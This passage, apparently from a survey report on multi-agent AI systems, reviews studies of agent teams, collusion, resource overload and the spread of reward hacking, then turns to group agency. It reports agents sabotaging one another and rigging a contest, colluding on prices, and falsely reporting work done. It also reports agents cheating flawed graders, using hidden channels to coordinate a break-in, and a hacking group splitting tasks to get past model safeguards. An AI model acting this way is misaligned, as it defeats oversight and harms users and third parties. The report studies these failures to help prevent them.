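| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most accepted | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most accepted | Relatively high |

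With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts because each agent mostly kept to its own files. That is sensible when the parts are largely independent, but the parts of a game have to fit together. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked together and had a high rate of accepted changes, but their games were also poor, so smooth coordination was not enough to produce a good game.

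Larger teams also take more work to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, token use per agent rose again. This result covers only token use, so the best team size for software quality could be different.

### Task features that predict a gain

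Teams gain most when a task has parts that members can finish separately, but someone has to find the right way to divide it. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which six automated methods of organising AI teams nearly always did worse than making separate attempts and taking a vote, which often cost less than a tenth as much. On a task that required a lot of reading, however, a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated methods failed.

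It also helps if members can easily check an answer. In *The Task Space*, the advantage of human groups on creative tasks depended on whether people could verify the answers objectively. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

Team members can learn from one another when they have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same information, exchanging messages cannot add any, although discussion may still help by giving a model more time to work. When information is divided, even a large part of it may be useless without the rest. Suppose a fair coin is tossed three times, and each of three agents sees a different toss. They must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, but all three can work out the answer if they share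 what they saw, as groups must do with hidden profiles.

A team needs to know which members to believe, especially when most of them cannot check an answer themselves. Operators can test each model on similar questions with known answers and give the team the results. If one model is clearly the best at a certain kind of question, it may be simpler to send those questions to that model and skip the discussion.

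## Conflict, collusion and overload among AI agents

The teams in the previous section shared a goal, so the worst they could do was waste effort. Agents with different goals can also overload a resource they all need, fight one another, or cooperate at someone else's expense, even if each agent acts sensibly given its own goals.

### Failures sorted by what the agents want

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on the agents' goals and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

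Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. Having the same goal here means ranking every possible outcome in the same order. Two runners who each want the gold medal have different goals, because each prefers a different winner. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for ambulances by moving to the right, as in the United States, and another to move to the left, as in India. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

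Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but partly overlap end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any. This definition covers wars, lawsuits and overfishing.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete, such as sellers who agree to keep prices high.

Conflict can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent both send jobs to the same computer. Each can wait its turn or flood the computer with requests. The table shows how many jobs each agent completes in an hour, with the number for Ana's agent first.

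| | Ben's agent waits | Ben's agent floods |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ana's agent waits | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| Ana's agent floods | 14, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Ben's agent waits, Ana's completes 14 jobs by flooding and 10 by waiting. If Ben's agent floods, Ana's completes 4 by flooding and 2 by waiting. Flooding is therefore better for Ana's agent in both cases, and likewise for Ben's. But when both flood, each completes only 4 jobs, compared with 10 when both wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma would disappear if both agents worked for Ana and tried to maximise the total, which is highest when both wait.

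The same numbers could be the profits of two shops, where "wait" means keeping prices high and "flood" means undercutting. The shops earn more when both keep prices high, but their customers are better off when both undercut. Agents that are good at holding back together will therefore avoid overloading a computer, but they will also find it easier to collude.

### Overloading a shared resource

In one of its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. These figures measure wasted requests rather than lost work.

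This counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definitions if each agent cares only about its own jobs, and as miscoordination if all the agents want the system to run well.

People face the same problem with fisheries and pastures. Someone who takes more gets all of the benefit but shares the harm with everyone else who uses the resource. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that had avoided it, typically by making their own rules, watching one another and punishing offenders.

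In GovSim, a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of AI agents had to share a simulated resource, such as a lake or pasture, without exhausting it. Even the best of the 15 models tested, all now old, kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to cooperate.

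### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents could exchange private messages, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

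Collusion can pay because the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose *n* sellers would make a total profit of 100 per round at the agreed price. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns 100/n in each round. One that undercuts slightly can take almost the whole 100 once, but the others then cut their prices and nobody makes a profit again. If the sellers expect *T* more rounds and never know which will be the last, keeping to the agreement is more profitable when:

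T × 100/n > 100

This simplifies to *T* > *n*, so three sellers need to expect more than three rounds and eight sellers more than eight. To retaliate, the sellers also need to see one another's prices, which they could do on the public list.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement is, because sellers who compete fully also end up charging the same price. The sign of collusion is a price that stays well above cost.

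Most of the evidence from real markets concerns software simpler than language models. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with only two stations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany, describes another route to high prices. In the United States, the firm RealPage faced allegations that its software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. Landlords who followed the recommendations could have raised rents together without speaking to one another.

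A traditional cartel has to communicate, and its messages can become evidence in court, but agents that coordinate only by watching a price list leave no messages. Hammond and colleagues add that it may be hard to say whether a simple pricing algorithm intended to collude, and that existing laws may not cover what it does.

### Copies with incompatible instructions

To study conflict, Anthropic set up a situation based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

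With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Some trials ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and others when all three agreed to a truce.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended by force or never reached a settlement, and dozens were left unresolved.

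The truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because its agents sometimes locked the others out first and restored their access later. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly.

A truce may also fail to give the users what they wanted. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version that performed best. In one trial, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the others abandoned their users' instructions. In many other truces, the agents repaired the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in.

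States in an arms race can make a similar mistake when each arms itself for defence and sees the other's weapons as preparation for an attack. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Stopping to ask is a much better option for agents working on the same program than for rival states, because the agents usually have a common superior to appeal to.

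### Where the human comparisons fail

A program that sends 30 requests a second sends 108,000 in an hour, so it can make a shared computer unusable before anyone looks at it. A fishery, by comparison, may take years to collapse, which gives people time to notice and agree on limits. Speed also favours collusion, because sellers that change their prices every minute can expect many more rounds of pricing before a new competitor or a regulator appears, which makes undercutting less attractive.

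Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they may all overload a resource at once, whereas people who share a pasture differ, and some will hold back when others do not. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic observed, for example, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

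In theory, similarity could help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss an argument that an agent facing a copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. In the table above, only the outcomes 10, 10 and 4, 4 would then be possible, so both agents should wait. Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The agents in Anthropic's queue experiment flooded the system anyway. In a market, the same reasoning would favor keeping prices high.

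Agents that run the same model can still have different goals. The copies that sabotaged one another differed only in their instructions and in what had happened to them since they started.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Anthropic's experiments took place in closed simulations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday use by giving six agents persistent memory, email accounts and access to group chats. Four of the agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks, often trying to make them misbehave. The study shows that certain failures can happen, but it was not meant to measure how often they do.

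In one case, a researcher who owned neither of two agents told them to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a question. They continued for at least nine days and designed a set of rules for coordinating agents. This used only about 60,000 tokens, compared with the 27 million that Anthropic's team of security agents used. The agents' lack of a stopping point is more worrying. After a separate request to monitor a file, one of them left two programs running indefinitely and reported that the job was done.

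These failures fall outside the division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, because the agents did roughly what they were told and their goals did not clash. Hammond and colleagues deal separately with failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability.

An outsider can also create conflict between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a written "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added a special day for "security tests", the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked, an example of how bad practices can spread.

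Agreement between agents gave false reassurance in another case. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by messaging the account the impostor had supposedly taken over, and then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. If the story had been true, both would have made the same mistake.

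The agents also sometimes protected one another. When a researcher sent the same request to two agents, one refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later warned the other that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed to be more careful. Nobody had told them to discuss the request, although their owner had prompted them to check their email.

### Risks that build up through feedback

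Darius and colleagues classify risks mainly by how they develop, with less attention to the agents' goals. They list 17 risks in seven categories.

| Category | Risks |
| :- | :- |
| Communication | Agents communicate too little, communicate in ways people cannot follow, or react badly to changes in one another's behaviour |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and shapes later decisions |
| Limit (where the system settles over time) | Agents degrade one another's training data, copy harmful behaviour, follow the herd, or reinforce a bad pattern by adapting to it |
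| Exit | Agents lose trust in the system and leave it |
| Coalition-building | Agents form echo chambers, a few control the rest, or sellers collude without an explicit agreement |
| Resource management | Agents waste a shared resource or distribute it unfairly |
| Complexity | Safe agents form an unsafe system, small problems combine into chaos, or the system develops in unforeseen ways |

Herding is an example of feedback. Suppose a favourable forecast leads a few trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Agents that follow price trends then buy too. News outlets report the rise, and agents that trade on news buy more. As in an information cascade, the later buyers add little evidence of their own, but their purchases push up the price, which makes the original forecast look better than it was.

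In a second scenario, a government AI agent wrongly flags a benefits applicant as high-risk. Agents in other departments treat the flag as evidence and check the applicant more often. The extra checks uncover more irregularities, which seem to confirm the flag. This can happen even if no agent is hostile or greedy.

Darius and colleagues drew these risks from earlier research and the two imagined scenarios, and ran no experiments of their own. The welfare scenario builds on real automated systems, including SyRI in the Netherlands and Robodebt in Australia, but those were not networks of interacting AI agents. Operators can use the scenarios to decide what to monitor, but not to estimate how likely any of these failures is.

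### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents so far provide more evidence of unwanted cooperation than of fighting. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) discusses one in which OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during an artificial security test and coordinated a real break-in at another company, Hugging Face. In another incident, people planned the cooperation: a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude agents to get around the model's safeguards. These incidents are too few to show how common such behaviour is, especially since quiet failures are less likely to become public.

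Anderson warns that training against one kind of failure can encourage another. Training agents to defer to others may make them easier to draw into collusion, while training them to stick to their own task may make them more likely to fight. He cites a simulated vending business in which Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. A developer that makes its agents harder to exploit should therefore test whether they have become more aggressive.

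## How misconduct spreads in groups of AI agents and what restrains it

An AI agent that follows a rule when it works alone may break it after seeing another agent do so. Most experiments on this effect involve reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a programmer asked to write a sorting function that passes three tests could write code that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers without sorting anything. If the team keeps accepted work in a shared folder, everyone else can read the trick and use it.

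### Descriptive norms

People tend to do what they see others doing, even when they know better. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people went along with the actors about a third of the time. They conformed much less often if even one actor answered correctly.

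The psychologist Robert Cialdini distinguished descriptive norms, or what people usually do, from injunctive norms, or what people approve of. The two can conflict, as when a park has a sign against littering but litter all over the ground. In field experiments, people littered more where others already had. This differs from an information cascade, in which people use others' choices as evidence about a question they cannot answer themselves.

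### What one accepted cheat does

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Vaid preregistered the study's 17 experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and about four fifths of them ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

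Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the test or report the fault, but it could also cheat by writing code that gave the expected wrong answer.

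In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of programs their teammates had submitted. In most of these experiments, software labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because of the faulty test, the software accepted programs that cheated and rejected honest ones.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once an accepted cheat had appeared in the record, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

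This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and teams working on those would see more cheats and also cheat more, whether or not the examples influenced them. A third of the agents in these teams also cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team members with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

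In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied how many there were, which is a fairer test.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example made all three models far more likely to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it evidently understood the problem. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the result does not show whether the company's other models would behave the same way.

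The habit could carry over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes. In that case, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if its record had been empty.

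### Permission or a working method

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing it working code. Four of Vaid's results for GPT-5.6-luna help distinguish between these explanations.

| | No cheat in view | A cheat in view |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Without the sentence about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| With the sentence about acceptance | 44% | 96% |

The sentence alone, which gives agents a kind of permission to cheat but doesn't show them how, was enough to produce a lot of cheating. So was an unlabelled cheat, which shows them a method without official approval. Nearly every agent cheated when given both. These figures come from different experiments, and the cheat in the last one was also labelled "accepted", so small differences between them mean little.

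The best evidence that agents copy a cheat because it seems permitted comes from experiments that kept the cheat the same and changed its label. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents also often gave the cheat's acceptance as their reason for copying it, although a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour.

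Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by finding a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished agents with explicit permission to cheat (a score of 1) from agents working alone (0). Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak support.

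Permission cannot fully explain the spread of cheating. When Vaid had an AI reviewer judge the submissions, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. They had learned of a way to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

Whether the cheat came from another agent also made surprisingly little difference. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was shown as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was shown as their own earlier attempt. Vaid interprets the results through descriptive norms, but most of this effect did not require another agent's example. An "accepted" label is closer to an injunctive norm, and agents can benefit from reusing a method that works regardless of who thought of it.

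### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent could see the latest programs of six neighbours. The records had no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. When the planted honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

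Seeing honest agents fail can also encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. However, when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for when cheating grows. Suppose a small share *x* of the programs that pass the tests are cheats, and each new agent reads *k* of these programs as examples. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about *kx*. An agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none writes an honest program that passes with probability *u*. Among the next set of passing programs, the share of cheats is therefore about *kx*θ / *u*. Dividing by *x*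 gives the factor by which cheating grows or shrinks at each step:

R = kθ / u

This resembles the reproduction number of a disease. If *R* is above 1, a small amount of cheating grows, and if it is below 1, cheating dies out.

Suppose each agent reads five examples and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. On easy problems, which agents solve honestly 80% of the time, *R* is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. If 4% of the programs are cheats at first, 2.5% are cheats in the next round and 1.6% in the round after that. On hard problems, which agents solve honestly 25% of the time, *R* is 2, and the share of cheats doubles from 4% to 8% in one round. Agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on hard problems there is less honest work for newcomers to copy.

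Hu and colleagues then tested this with real models. They trained small open models on programming tasks with a flawed grader until the models cheated, then gave their programs to other models as examples. In most cases honest solutions diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, though, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro increased as each agent learned from the one before, even after the original cheater had left. The code comments also came to justify the cheat more often and more persuasively.

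Models differed greatly in how readily they copied. Given ten examples from one of the trained cheaters, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17% of the time, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever. But when GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could try again, it cheated in about a quarter of cases. In Vaid's study, the OpenAI models were the ones that cheated. The company that made a model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will copy a cheat, and testing only first attempts can miss cheating on later ones.

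Cheating also spread through written plans. When an agent trained to cheat planned the work and an honest agent wrote the code, up to 41% of problems ended in at least one cheat, depending on the model, compared with almost none when the planner was honest. A cheater can also gain influence without making other agents cheat. Several coordinating agents chose a programmer for each task partly by its past results, and they favoured the cheater because its programs passed so often.

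### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

Vaid and Hu set out to study cheating, but Google DeepMind came across it while studying how a large group of agents collaborates. Six of its researchers, led by Paglieri, described the result in a September 2026 case study. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof that the grader accepted. Their instructions warned that any cheating would be detected and receive no credit.

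In the first hour, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent, stuck on a hard conjecture, found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. Other agents found these proofs in the library, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes the grader had marked all 34 remaining problems as solved.

| What the agents did | Share |
| :- | :- |
| Cheated and dismissed the rules | 9% |
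| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected to the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, far fewer than in Vaid's teams, but most of the others had not noticed that cheating was possible. Of those that did notice, more than a third cheated. A few cheaters were enough to use up the whole set of problems, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof. This rule also gave the agents a reason to hurry, which Vaid's agents did not have. One agent changed its mind about cheating after seeing others cheat without consequence and concluding that the threat in the instructions was a bluff.

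The objectors audited the library, warned their peers, organised a boycott and asked for the cheaters to lose their credit. One confirmed that the trick worked and then declined to use it. The objectors also sent complaints through a channel they believed led to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

Agents can also organise themselves on a much larger scale. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, which often delegated parts of them further. Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the group, occasionally under pressure from other agents. Training may partly explain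 their cooperativeness. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to pursue objectives together.

### How a group can lose sight of ethics

A group can behave worse than its members would alone even if no agent sets a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, a consultancy had to propose ways for a client to make or save money, in situations based on real cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

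Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation and missing fewer cases of sepsis. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap on those tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

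Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. When the work was divided, an agent asked only for financial projections thought only about those, whereas a single agent had to consider the whole plan. And when an agent did raise an ethical concern, the others often ignored the concern and stopped emailing that agent. In one software project, an agent that had written a balanced method for ranking articles approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

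This resembles a hidden profile in which the unshared information is an objection, except that some agents did speak up and the group then cut them off.

The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1. The gap nearly closed on two kinds of task with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
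| Treating sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so teams remained just as far behind. The GPT models showed little or no gap between single agents and teams, but this is only mildly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the team's procedures. Teams of AI agents are not always less ethical than single agents, but testing a model by itself can miss the cases in which they are.

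### Honest warnings and open channels

Objectors have more influence if they speak before the cheat has official approval. In one of Vaid's experiments, an unlabelled cheat led 54 of 84 agents to cheat. When an honest agent also posted a warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, 18 did. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. In another experiment, a single warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

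However, if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. The warning's placement also mattered, since a note that an honest agent placed above its own program in an accepted record had almost no effect.

This may help explain why the objectors in DeepMind's study achieved so little. The system accepted each false proof and added it to the library before anyone could object. By the time the objectors had worked out what was happening, other agents could see that cheating earned credit.

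The DeepMind researchers nevertheless argue for keeping communication open. The library and message board that spread the trick also let honest agents discover it and warn others. The Indian Express quotes their view that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, so operators should provide channels that people can audit. The OpenAI incident supports the prediction about unmonitored channels, because those agents began to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated.

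It is less clear that openness did more good than harm in the DeepMind study. The objectors did not save any of the remaining problems, and the press reports describe no comparison with agents that lacked a shared library. Operators may be able to let agents talk freely and still limit the harm if they keep submissions out of the library until something better than the original grader has checked them. Vaid similarly recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

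A reviewer can help catch cheating, but it should judge the work without knowing the original result. Hu and colleagues found that separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the program had passed the tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking the AI programmers to review their own code reduced cheating in every model tested, though most models still cheated sometimes.

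### Penalties

The communities that Ostrom studied often punished offenders with graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher for repeated or serious offences. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers treat the library as a shared resource too and recommend similar sanctions for groups of agents. They also want agents to help make the rules, but the study did not test either idea.

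An AI agent can break a rule more often when it is told of a mild, unlikely penalty than when it is told of no penalty. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier of printer cartridges. The law required an environmentally certified supplier, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated only the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. When they instead said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it always complied.

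In the second case, breaking the law saves more than the expected fine. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480, much less than the $2,400 saved. If "likely" means 80%, the larger fine has an expected cost of $5,760. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect in Israeli day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of being late.

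Five of the 12 models, however, always complied with the firmly worded requirement, with or without the small fine. Graduated sanctions may still work for the other seven if the first penalty comes with a clear threat of a larger one. Okamoto and colleagues did not test this.

News of a penalty can raise compliance more than the threat of one. In a version of the test with a weakly enforced rule, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after reading that another company had been fined. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was clear in only two models. This fits the behaviour of the DeepMind agent that saw cheats go unpunished.

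The same kind of news was less effective in Vaid's study, where 68% of agents copied a cheat despite reading that the cheater had been penalised. This may be because they had no honest way to pass the test, and the news came with code that did pass it. Okamoto's agents, by contrast, could comply by choosing a more expensive supplier.

Penalties also work only if someone can detect the offence. Han simulated a group in which some members gained by giving false reports. Auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. When an audit could not tell whether a report was false, penalties of any size made no difference. That result follows almost directly from the simulation's design, but it is easy to overlook in practice. In the DeepMind study, the threat of zero credit had little effect because the grader could not recognise the false proofs.

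Han also tried to test penalties on real language models, but the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there was no misconduct to deter.

### Better rules or better models

An operator with a misbehaving group could change its rules or use a more capable model. Han compared the two approaches. In the simulation with false reports, agents with a 10% audit were 13.5 percentage points more accurate than somewhat more capable agents without one. In another test, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. As in Han's clue-card puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B with software-checked reports beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B with unchecked ones, here by 68 points. More reasoning did not help the larger model because all its reports shared the same mistake.

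Han also tested whether the content of a rule mattered by trying broken versions, which kept the procedure but made the information it relied on useless. Working rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 much more than broken ones in three kinds of task. They made no difference with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it could already do what the rules were meant to achieve. These comparisons used only ten trials each, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

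In the tasks where Claude needed no rules, all the relevant information was visible. A stronger model can make a rule unnecessary if the rule only helps agents organise or interpret what they can already see, but it cannot replace an audit that adds new information, such as whether a report matches the original record. Greater ability also does not make an agent honest, since several of the most capable models in Hu's tests copied cheats that weaker ones ignored.

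## What makes a group a single agent

People often say that a firm wants higher profits or that a court believes a witness. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, considers when such statements are literally true. He counts something as an agent if it has beliefs and goals and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A firm may meet these conditions, but a group of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street does not. In List's view, a group of workers on strike does not meet them either, because the agents are still the individual workers, even though they act together.

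A group can hardly act on contradictory beliefs. Majority voting, an obvious way to settle what a group believes, can produce contradictions even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat are judges in a breach-of-contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

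| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana and Cat find that there was a valid contract, and Ben and Cat find that the defendant broke it. Only Cat finds both, so only she finds the defendant liable. Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable.

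Legal scholars noticed this problem in the 1980s. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions. In one of their examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. If each employee doubts a different point, every point has a two-to-one majority, yet all three employees oppose buying the device.

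The votes can also be months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it also refuses to borrow, it must cut other spending, but in September a majority may vote against that.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem applies to two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, as well as the combined claim "P and Q" and its denial. Each person's judgements are complete (they accept either a claim or its denial), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from the claims they accept). The theorem sets three conditions for a rule that turns these judgements into the group's:

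- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgements that such people could hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on what members think of that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

No rule that meets all three conditions always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

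The court example shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant broke it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, the court must treat these three claims alike because each has two supporters. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "P and Q" to be complete, but "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected.

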